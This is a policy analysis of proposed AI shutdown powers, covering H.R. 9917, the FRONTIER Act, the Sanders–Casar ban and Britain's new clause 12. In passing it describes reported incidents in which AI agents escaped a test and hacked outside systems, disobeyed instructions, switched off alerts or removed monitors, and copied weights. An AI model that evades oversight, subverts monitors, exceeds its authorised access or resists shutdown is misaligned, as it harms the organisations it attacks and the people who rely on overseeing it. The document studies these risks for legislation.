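**Before ordering a company to act, the Secretary must determine that a covered incident "has occurred".** Several descriptions of the bill suggest a wider power. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the government could act when a deployed system poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm. Rozen (2026) likewise reported in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* that officials could shut down models that put human life or the economy at risk. The bill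 uses the words "credible risk" only in the passage on what companies should be technically able to do. A company might therefore have to build the means to slow a model in response to a credible risk, but the Secretary could not order it to slow the model until an incident had occurred.

H.R. 9917 has no capability trigger, so it would not apply just because testing showed that a model could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon, even if the developer kept selling it. Lieu compares the bill to the powers of agencies that recall contaminated food, dangerous toys and defective cars, but regulators can recall a car with a serious safety defect before it crashes. The lack of a capability trigger does protect companies against orders based on speculation, which was the main complaint about the June export controls.

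Three of the four incidents require no minimum harm, so the Secretary could sometimes act against a misbehaving system before it causes a disaster. If a model subverts its monitor, for example, the Secretary could act immediately, even if nobody has been injured. But if a system does exactly what a malicious customer asks, the government would probably have to wait for ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

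The bill excludes incidents that occur during testing. Without this exclusion, every successful attempt to provoke bad behaviour in a laboratory could become a reportable incident, which would give companies a reason to test less. But the exclusion also appears to exempt the Hugging Face breach, which prompted the bill, because the breach began inside a test, as Broadband Breakfast pointed out. It added that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, but OpenAI had not released one of the models involved.

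The government's lawyers could reply that the agents had left the test by the time they were on the internet, since red-teaming under the bill takes place in a controlled environment. That argument has some force, but OpenAI could rely on the phrase "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. Even if the government won, its order might cover the released GPT model that took part but not the research model that did most of the hacking.

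In August, Rep. Ted Lieu told CNBC that Congress had to act this year because models were already hacking other companies without authorisation (Lieu's office, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). But the exclusion seems to apply to those incidents too, including the ones at Anthropic and Meta. Congress could fix this by limiting the exclusion to conduct whose effects stay inside the test environment.

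**Unintended goals and unintended methods.** The definition of a loss-of-control scenario depends on the system's goal. In the Medicare case, OpenAI intended the agent's goal of researching medical spending, but not its method. Lieu himself wrote that the model behind the Hugging Face breach was not malicious and "was just trying to finish its homework".

A Secretary could argue that breaking into the portal was an intermediate goal that OpenAI never intended, or that disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting is enough without any finding about goals. OpenAI could answer that the bill presents such disobedience only as an example of pursuing an unintended goal. A trigger should avoid this kind of dispute, because resolving it requires a theory of what an AI system was trying to do. If the definition were based on unauthorised actions, such as entering a computer system without permission,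 officials could rely on records.

The October cases at OpenAI fit the bill's terms much better. Switching off alerts or removing a monitor plausibly counts as subverting a monitoring mechanism and concealing actions from it, and the bill does not require harm to any outsider.

The same breadth could bring in trivial events. An agent that leaves a failed command out of a log has arguably concealed an action from a monitoring mechanism. If the department received a report of every such omission, its staff would struggle to find the serious ones. More importantly, a Secretary who wanted to act against a company would almost always have an incident to cite. In the Burah case of 1878, the condition in the statute amounted to little more than an official's opinion, and a very low threshold has nearly the same effect. The main restraint would then be the proportionality requirement, which a court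 would apply after the order had taken effect. A minimum level of seriousness for concealment would help, as would a rule that minor cases must be reported but cannot justify a shutdown.

The sponsors also presented the bill as an answer to the June export controls. Rep. Ted Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), says the bill addresses the problems caused by both that episode and the Hugging Face breach. The June order rested on a fear of jailbreaks. Nobody had died, the damage was hypothetical, and a model answering a user's prompts is not obviously pursuing a goal of its own, so it is doubtful that any of the four incidents had occurred. The bill also leaves the Commerce Department's export powers unchanged. An administration worried about another model could use the same letter again before anything has happened.

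### Models inside companies and models on the internet

Developers usually have a new model for some time before they sell it, and may never sell the models they use for their own research. As written, H.R. 9917 does not cover these models, because it applies only to entities that make the technology available to a third party and earn revenue from it. A company could use an unreleased model to write code, run experiments and help train the next model without having to show that it could shut the model down. If AI research becomes largely automated, much of the danger would arise during this internal use.

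The Secretary might be able to close the gap by rule, since the bill directs the department to consider work that could advance AI in national security. But a rule that dropped the third-party and revenue requirements for some companies would change the bill's basic design, and a company would almost certainly challenge it in court. Congress could avoid the lawsuit by stating that the bill applies to internal use.

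Lieu said on CNBC that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, whose weights can be downloaded. Once a developer puts the weights on the internet, people can copy the model, modify it and run it on their own machines. An order to stop running the model would apply only to the developer's own service, because the developer cannot control those copies. At the time, American officials were already debating whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which were quickly catching up with the best American models.

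The bill could in theory reach a large cloud company that hosts an open-weight model for customers, if the company earned $500 million a year from that model. The government could then interrupt much of the convenient commercial access, but not the use of copies on private servers, which a person planning an attack would have good reason to choose. Lieu did not rule out adding open-weight models to an alert system later. An alert would at least give hospitals, banks and power companies time to protect themselves. That may be the most any government can do once the weights are public, and any stronger control would have to come before the release.

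A closed model that copies its weights to an outside computer creates the same difficulty. The bill treats unauthorised access to the weights as an example of loss of control, so the Secretary could issue an order at once, but the developer's off switch would not reach the copy. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut off its electricity. Their legal authority is uncertain, and they would first have to find the machines. Even then, the data centre's backup power might keep the system running, as happened in two recent cases when data centres lost their grid connection.

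Colgan and colleagues regard a power cut as a weak backstop and expect that, if companies refused to act, the realistic option would be to go through the courts. They criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. H.R. 9917 is somewhat better because it requires companies to maintain a shutdown capability and allows the department to inspect the result of an order. It does not require regular drills, the simplest way to discover that a switch doesn't work, but the Secretary could try to add them by rule.

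### The case for the bill and the case against it

The sponsors' best argument is that, as Lieu wrote, "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." He pointed out that in June the government had to improvise with a trade law that offered nothing between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued soon after the June order that the government has enormous power over advanced AI as a national-security asset but no coherent framework for when to use it or by what standard. H.R. 9917 would at least name an official, list possible measures and provide an appeal.

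Supporters add that no law currently guarantees that a company can stop its own model. They also cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring this capability. The poll is evidence of public support for the duty on companies, but weaker evidence of support for letting a cabinet member order a shutdown.

That power worries critics. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, published by Lawfare, object that it remains dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. The objection about who decides is the weakest, since H.R. 9917 names the Secretary. The objection about what gets shut off is stronger, because one model may run inside a chatbot, a coding tool and thousands of other companies' products, and the bill gives no guidance on whether an incident in one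 of them justifies stopping the others. The objection about when is the most serious, because the bill's definitions of the incidents leave so much room for dispute.

People may also distrust the official the bill names. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* stresses that the Trump administration would decide when to use the power. People who disliked the June order may fear that the same administration would use it too readily. Others may fear that it would be too reluctant. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that President Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" in September and promised not to hinder the industry's growth. The appeal and the report to Congress protect fairly well against excessive use, but the bill offers almost no protection against a Secretary who declines to act.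 It could require the Secretary to issue a written decision within a day of receiving a report, or to publish an explanation whenever the Secretary finds an incident and orders no action.

An opinion article in CyberScoop argues that mandatory kill switches would weaken the infrastructure that comes to depend on AI agents and discourage foreign governments from using American systems. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that the switch would cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. Both concerns have some basis, because a shutdown mechanism is an attractive target for attackers, and a sudden shutdown could interrupt services that people need.

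But under the bill, the company controls the switch and the government has no direct access to it. A company that hosts its own model can already turn it off, as Anthropic did for every customer in June, so foreign buyers face that risk with or without H.R. 9917. The bill should give more attention to the danger of interrupting essential services. The Secretary must consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules for companies, but the section on emergency orders mentions only proportionality. Congress could require the Secretary to consider a backup system or an earlier version of the model before ordering a full shutdown.

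### Where the bill stands

At the end of November, H.R. 9917 was still in the House Committee on Homeland Security. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the "lame duck" session between the November election and the start of the new Congress, and he told Bloomberg Government on 9 November that this could be done. On 18 November, House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus, the party's fourth-ranking post in the House, starting in January.

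Quick passage looks unlikely. In September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators did not expect any of the AI bills then before Congress to move. Later that month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to Lau and colleagues, and the White House chose a voluntary accord with the largest companies. Lieu has tried to win over the industry by asking whether it would prefer one federal rule or fifty state ones. But H.R. 9917 offers companies little in return, because it has no clause overriding state AI laws, and Lieu has said he would reject a bill that barred states from exceeding federal standards.

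This Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If the bill has not passed by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. They would have a friendlier House, in which Lieu helps set the agenda, but would still need the Senate's approval and either the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

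## Other American proposals for emergency orders, limits and a ban

California nearly required an off switch for AI two years before H.R. 9917 reached Congress. SB 1047, the state's 2024 safety bill, would have required developers to be able to fully shut down a model, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A June 2025 report by experts advising the state avoided the bill's more divisive provisions, including the shutdown requirement, according to Slashdot's *California AI policy report warns of irreversible harms*. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires companies to report serious safety incidents but not to maintain an off switch.

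### California's new recommendations

Newsom has since changed course. On 18 November 2026 his office published recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified procedures for shutting down their models. The state could cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement and, in an emergency, order an immediate shutdown. Newsom leaves office in January, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

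State officials would judge whether there is an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) describes a power for them to shut down systems "they deem dangerous". If legislators adopted that wording, they would fix shutdown as the remedy in advance and leave nearly everything else to the officials.

The proposed cap, by contrast, could be too narrow. The governor's office describes recursive self-improvement as a scenario in which a model can design its own successor "without human input". If that became the legal definition, a company could avoid the cap by having one engineer approve each design. The AI-driven acceleration that METR found at Anthropic involved many human researchers, so the cap might not cover the development that prompted it.

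Under a proposed California ballot measure, a new commission would review notices of planned "capability expansions" and could delay the expansions in limited circumstances, according to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office. The commission could also issue emergency orders to address imminent catastrophic harm, and fine a company up to 20% of its California revenue for certain violations.

### The FRONTIER Act

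Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 23 July, the same day as the AI Kill Switch Act. They had developed it as part of a larger package, the Great American AI Act, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the bill as the core of that package without the sections on the workforce, cybersecurity and research.

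Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model on finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

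1. It gives help that is not publicly available with the development or release of a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
2. Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

Because the condition for an order is a risk, the Secretary can act before anyone is harmed. An order could stop a model that tests show can guide an untrained person to a biological weapon. H.R. 9917 would not allow such an order. Unlike H.R. 9917, the FRONTIER Act also applies to models that a company uses only internally, and it has no general exception for events that begin inside a test. It would therefore cover the research model that did most of the hacking in the Hugging Face breach, if that model was large enough.

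The size requirement is 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The emergency power has no revenue requirement, so it could apply to a company that has not yet sold anything. Officials may raise the computing threshold but not lower it, and they need to review it only every two years. If better methods let a developer build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computation, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

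**The word "imminent" barely limits the Secretary's power under the bill.** The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a risk can be present today even if the disaster is years away. Suppose a company's security is so poor that a thief might steal its model at some point in the next five years and use it to build a weapon. On a literal reading, the Secretary could order a suspension now. The company would argue that "imminent" should carry its ordinary meaning, and a court might agree, but under the bill's procedure the ruling could come weeks after the order took effect.

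The definition is also unclear about how to treat help that other companies' models can give. Help with a weapon counts only if it "is not publicly available". A separate exception covers information that people can find elsewhere, but only from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). In June Anthropic argued that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. It could cite the "publicly available" wording to argue that the help was already available, while the Secretary could cite the exception to argue that rival models do not count.

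Each reading has a drawback. If rival models count, one company's dangerous release could excuse everyone else's. If they do not count, the Secretary could suspend a model that adds nothing to what attackers already have. Congress should choose one reading before the next dispute.

### How an order would start and end

The bill divides an emergency order into two stages.

| | Provisional order | Final order |
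|---|---|---|
| **What the Secretary needs** | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | A written finding that gives the facts and reasons |
| **Before the order** | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time | A provisional order already in force |
| **Duration** | At most 45 days | 90 days, renewable after a new finding |
| **Challenge within the department** | A hearing, with a decision within 30 days, or a request to lift the order, with a decision within 14 | A request to lift the order, with a decision within 14 days |
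| **Challenge in court** | Constitutional claims only, until a final order follows | Federal district court in Washington, D.C. |

Every order must state the criteria for lifting it and describe any corrective action that would remove the danger. The Secretary must lift the order once the company meets those criteria. H.R. 9917 has no equivalent requirements, and Anthropic had no such list of criteria in June. The Secretary can restrict particular users, purposes or channels of access instead of withdrawing a model worldwide. An order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs.

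Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that defies an order faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day. That is half the maximum in H.R. 9917, so the most lucrative models would again earn more than the fine. But wilful violations also carry up to ten years in prison, which an executive could not treat as a business expense.

The bill's main weakness as a protection against misuse is its limits on court review. If a provisional order lapses or the Secretary lifts it without issuing a final order, a judge may never review it except on constitutional grounds. A provisional order that lasted 18 days, as the June export controls did, could take a company's best product off the market and end before the company had any right to ordinary judicial review. The company could request a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence, but the Secretary or a hearing officer chosen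 by the Secretary would decide the result. Allowing a court to suspend a provisional order after about a week would reduce this danger without delaying the initial response.

To keep the government from improvising again, the bill would also make its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A court could block an action that bypassed it. But the rule would cover only restrictions made on that ground. An administration could cite a lesser danger, or a different concern such as the transfer of technology abroad, and use export controls as before. The June directive gave no details of the government's concern, so Anthropic would have struggled to prove whether the rule covered it.

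*Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the bill would also apply only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake, and would leave the Commerce Department as effectively the only agency able to stop a model. Having one responsible agency would spare companies conflicting orders but leave the public with no substitute if that agency failed to act.

### The decision that remains

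The FRONTIER Act would specify in advance who decides on an emergency order, what the order can contain, how long it lasts and how it ends, but would leave open whether a particular event is serious enough to justify one.

Suppose the Secretary had learned of the Hugging Face breach while it was under way. The agents had escaped their developer's control and were carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, so two of the three kinds of conduct were present. The Secretary would have had to decide whether there was a material risk of more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The agents were looking for help with a test, and most of their actions failed. But they had gained administrator-level access within 13 hours, and nobody outside OpenAI could have known what they would try next. If one adviser put the chance of a billion-dollar loss at 1% and another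 at one in a million, the Secretary would have no guidance from the bill on which estimate to believe, or on whether 1% is "material".

People would have to answer these questions with poor information while the company's lawyers argued that the danger had passed. The same uncertainty would give a Secretary who was reluctant to act a defensible reason to wait.

One clause in the bill could settle part of the decision in advance. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing the risk, the department must apply them before making the finding for a final order. But the bill does not require the Secretary to publish any methods, and a provisional order can go ahead without the assessment. Congress could set a deadline for publishing the methods and require them to list test results and recorded events, such as unauthorised entry into a hospital's control system. Anything on the list would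 count as an imminent catastrophic risk unless the Secretary explained in writing why it did not.

The bill does more to ensure that the question reaches the Secretary. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred, while H.R. 9917 allows 15 days. These incidents include loss of control, unauthorised access to a model's weights, and deception that subverts monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Members of the public may also report incidents, which would help in a case like the Hugging Face breach, where the victim noticed before the developer.

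The largest developers must also hire a licensed *independent verification organisation*, a body outside both the company and the government that assesses whether their safety measures are adequate. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. But it must first determine that the model's safety measures fall short, and the bill treats those measures as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An optimistic estimate of a model's economic value could therefore delay a warning. The Secretary also has no obligation to respond to the referral.

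These are the terms of the July bill. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a section-by-section summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text to follow.

### A "serious and immediate danger"

The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline of a rival proposal, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. It would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes a "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

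In ordinary usage, that phrase covers less severe dangers than the FRONTIER Act does, because a danger to ten people is serious, but it is stricter about timing, because the danger must be immediate. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon over several months might meet the FRONTIER Act's test but not this one. A model that was disrupting one hospital might meet this test but not the FRONTIER Act's. The sponsors' announcement does not name the official who would make the finding. Beyer says they are still seeking advice on the text, so they have time to add a definition, an official and a deadline.

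The two proposals also differ over what states may do. Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as a floor that states may exceed. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. It does not list emergency shutdown orders, so California could probably keep a power to shut a model down but lose the independent tests and expanded reports it would use to decide when to do so. The bill partly makes up for this by letting state attorneys general receive the federal reports, though California would still depend on what Washington had asked companies to disclose.

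### A ban based on a list of traits

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and unveiled the bill itself on 23 September. They described its purpose in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) as stopping the construction of "machines humans cannot control".

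Sanders and Casar's bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals who break the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

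The first definition may already set the threshold too low for its purpose. People generally use "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, but this definition requires only that a system match human ability, without specifying whether that means an average person's or an expert's. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its Astra model, which its president, Greg Brockman, said could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A prosecutor could quote Brockman's remark as evidence that the permanent ban applied to a product already on sale.

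Conditional laws usually impose a restriction once a condition is met. This pause instead starts when the bill becomes law and ends when a new cabinet-level agency is running and has established its rules and review processes. The people running the agency would therefore largely determine how long the pause lasts, even if Congress thought it had fixed the length. A government that wanted the pause to continue could set up the agency slowly, and one that opposed the pause could issue weak rules quickly.

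The bill also prohibits systems that might be steps toward superintelligence. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, explains that a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them. The first is an ability to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development. Another concerns circumventing restrictions to hack into computers.

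### Whether existing AI already has the traits

Reason objects that the bill would outlaw the systems that leading laboratories develop today. As evidence, it cites the sponsors' September press release, which stated that current models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both descriptions match traits listed in the bill.

The objection is convincing on hacking. After the break-ins that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the summer, the companies would struggle to show that no current model has the trait, though they could dispute its exact scope.

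The research trait is more debatable. Reason accepts that people could argue over whether METR's findings at Anthropic amount to "greatly" accelerating research, but contends that "automate" needs no such qualification. That argument works only if automating part of the process is enough, in which case the bill would also cover simple programs that researchers have used for years to try out different training settings. If "the process" means the whole of AI research, current systems probably fall short, since OpenAI's agents, working without help, still fail more than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks. American courts tend to resolve real ambiguity in criminal statutes in the defendant's favour, which supports the narrower reading. But few executives would risk 20 years in prison by relying on courts to adopt it, especially because the penalties also apply to reckless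 violations.

Sanders and Casar could reply that the bill's purpose is to cover existing systems. Sanders told the Associated Press that it "doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down'" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Several employees of AI companies support the bill because they consider the present course too dangerous. According to the sponsors' summary, the bill also directs the new agency to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, which suggests that companies could repair some models instead of destroying them. But a ban on possessing a model with a listed trait is hard to reconcile with a programme for repairing it, unless the law gives companies time to comply.

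This reply is coherent, but it changes what Congress would vote on. If a listed trait is already present when the law takes effect, the list becomes an immediate ban on products that people use rather than a trigger for a future danger. The bill then loses the main political advantage of deciding in advance, because people who doubt that AI is close to being dangerous have no reason to support it. Cappelletti reports that the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much less.

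Banning a trait that every leading model shares also gives prosecutors back the discretion that a list is supposed to remove. The Justice Department would probably not prosecute every company, every investor and everyone who had downloaded a capable model, so it would have to choose whom to charge, and companies would infer the real limit from its choices. Congress could avoid this by setting a level and a test for each trait, and by giving companies a fixed period to bring existing models into compliance. The level would need to be above what current systems can do if the law is to work as a trigger, or openly below it if Congress wants a ban.

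In November, Casar told a podcast that a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be "a really important priority" in the new Congress and might win Republican votes, Reason reports. Asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the existing bill, which uses the term once and doesn't define it. California's phrase, "without human input", might exempt any company that keeps an engineer in the process, while "automate or greatly accelerate" arguably applies to several companies now. A possible compromise is to limit how long AI agents may run experiments or change a model's training before a person reviews the work. Inspectors could check compliance against a company's records, but they would also have to check that the reviewer had actually examined the work.

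## Shutdown and withdrawal powers in Britain and the European Union

Orders under the American bills go to the companies that develop AI models. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, so a British minister who wanted to stop a dangerous model might have nobody in the country to give the order to. A group of British MPs therefore proposed a power over the data centres where models run. The European Union already has the power to remove a model from its market.

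### New clause 12

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is a government bill that updates Britain's rules for protecting the computer systems behind essential services. In 2026, Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, proposed an amendment to it, new clause 12. The campaign group ControlAI worked with him on the proposal, according to its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Eleven other MPs, including Labour and Conservative members, sponsored the clause.

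UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would allow regulations to give the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of a data centre, or of AI systems it runs, in an "AI security or operational emergency". Because the regulations "may" confer these powers but need not, Parliament could pass the clause and the minister could still have no power to order a shutdown if a government opposed to the idea left the regulations unwritten.

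For an emergency to exist, the Secretary of State must have reasonable grounds to believe three things:

1. One or more relevant computer networks have suffered a security or operational compromise.
2. An AI system that a data centre makes available caused the compromise or contributed to it, whether or not the system acted autonomously.
3. The compromise poses a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

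This is a judged trigger that requires both an incident and a risk. The incident must already have happened, but the minister does not have to wait for deaths. A criminal's deliberate use of AI counts as much as a system's own misbehaviour. H.R. 9917, the American AI Kill Switch Act, is weak on both points. However, the British clause would not cover a model that helped someone make a biological weapon unless a computer network had also been compromised.

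The clause would also do less about secret development than its supporters suggest. In Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, says it would help if the government believed someone was developing superintelligent AI on British soil. But the definitions cover only systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services, so a model that a laboratory kept to itself would not count. ControlAI also points out that the clause could put a definition of superintelligence into law for the first time, but the term appears only in a duty to report to Parliament every six months on possible causes of emergencies.

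The clause is better on preparation. The regulations would have to make data centre operators install the equipment needed for a shutdown, provide a secure channel to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises, which H.R. 9917 does not require. Before reopening, an operator would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. The minister would have to explain the direction to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House.

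Computer Weekly reports that operators could challenge a shutdown in the High Court, but the clause provides that route only when officials intervene because they believe an operator has broken the rules on preparation or is about to. If officials closed the premises themselves, for example, the court could cancel the requirements or order compensation. An operator that obeyed the minister's direction would have to rely on ordinary judicial review, in which a court decides whether an official acted lawfully.

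### When a data centre has other customers

An order to switch off a model affects its users, while an order to close a data centre affects everyone whose data or software is there, including organisations that have nothing to do with AI. During the Commons debate on 16 June, recorded in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), Sobel quoted the government's view that data centres "underpin almost all economic activity". Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, cited an estimate that Amazon and Microsoft together hold 70% to 80% of the public cloud market. She added that the government does not track how much it depends on the two companies.

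Closing a large cloud facility could interrupt tax collection or access to hospital records. Large-scale disruption to essential services is one of the dangers that justify a shutdown under the clause, but a shutdown could itself cause such disruption. The clause does not require the minister to compare the two harms or to try a milder step first.

The minister could avoid much of this damage by ordering only the AI system to be shut down. But many operators rent space and power to customers who own the machines, and may not know which machines run a particular model. If an operator cannot isolate those machines, the minister would have to shut down the whole building to stop the model.

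Even that shutdown might not stop the model, because large providers often run the same model in several countries and can redirect requests when one site fails. A hospital that keeps its records at a single site can't switch to another, so the shutdown could hurt the hospital more than the intended target. The rule on reopening would prolong the interruption for other customers, who would have to wait for the operator to complete its review. The clause mentions court relief for the operator or provider, but not for these customers.

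Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026) records the minister Kanishka Narayan explaining in February that the bill uses a data centre's capacity as a proxy for how essential it is. Smaller centres could still come under its rules as critical suppliers. Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, later proposed that the communications regulator also consider a centre's customer base and its links with essential services. If the regulator kept a record of these, a minister could see before an emergency which centres needed backup arrangements and which could close with little harm to others.

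### The Lords amendment and the government's answer

The government did not back new clause 12, and the bill went to the Lords without the clause. At the same stage, MPs voted 255 to 77 against a clause that would only have required a strategy on foreign technology, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron then tabled a revised version, which appears in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). It extends the preparation duty to "AI providers", the companies that deploy AI systems on a substantial scale, so the minister could give an order to the company that runs the model. Breaking the rules on preparation could lead to two years in prison.

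The revision also partly covers unreleased models. A compromise caused by any AI system operating from a data centre could now count as an emergency, but the minister could order the shutdown of an individual system only if it was deployed on a substantial scale. If an internal research model like the one in the Hugging Face breach ran in a British data centre, the minister could close the data centre but not order the company to stop the model. Allowing orders against any system that contributed to the emergency would correct this.

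Kidron also proposed a clause requiring certain AI services to get approval from the government's AI Security Institute before release. Approval would require demonstrating that the services could not cross listed red lines, which include evading shutdown, replicating autonomously and "substantially accelerating sophisticated attacks" on critical infrastructure. Proving that a model lacks an ability is very hard, and several current models might fail the test on cyberattacks. Some of the red lines also depend on "a given level of confidence", which the clause does not specify.

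Kelly (2026) reported in September, in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, that peers were calling for emergency powers. The government refused within days. The Cabinet Office said on 11 September that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", according to Lloyd (2026), in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI*. The government reasoned that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if it remained available elsewhere or if others developed similar systems abroad, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which draws on a BBC report.

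That is a good argument against relying on a national ban to keep a model away from attackers, who can use a foreign copy. It is much weaker when the system causing the damage runs in a British building, or when British hospitals have connected it to their networks, because cutting it off would then stop at least part of the harm. The government's cybersecurity agency applies the same reasoning to individual organisations. It recommends that they be able to "pull the plug" on an AI agent that behaves unexpectedly, as CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard* reports. But organisations acting separately may respond too late, or not at all, when one faulty model affects hundreds of them.

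The British government tabled an amendment on 19 October intended to help it understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Consultation and secondary legislation would follow. Smith (2026), in the critical commentary *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says ministers would gain broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and penalise those that did not cooperate. A foreign developer could come under the rules as a critical supplier if, for example, a British energy company used its model.

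Smith fears that such rules would delay Britain's access to new models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. This partly supports her concern, but Britain had no general AI law, so much of its 7% probably had other causes. A power confined to emergencies should also deter companies less than a test before every release.

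Ministers share the concern. On 7 December, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reported Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds's warning that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models. Neither version of the last-resort power appears to have become law.

### The power in the EU's AI Act

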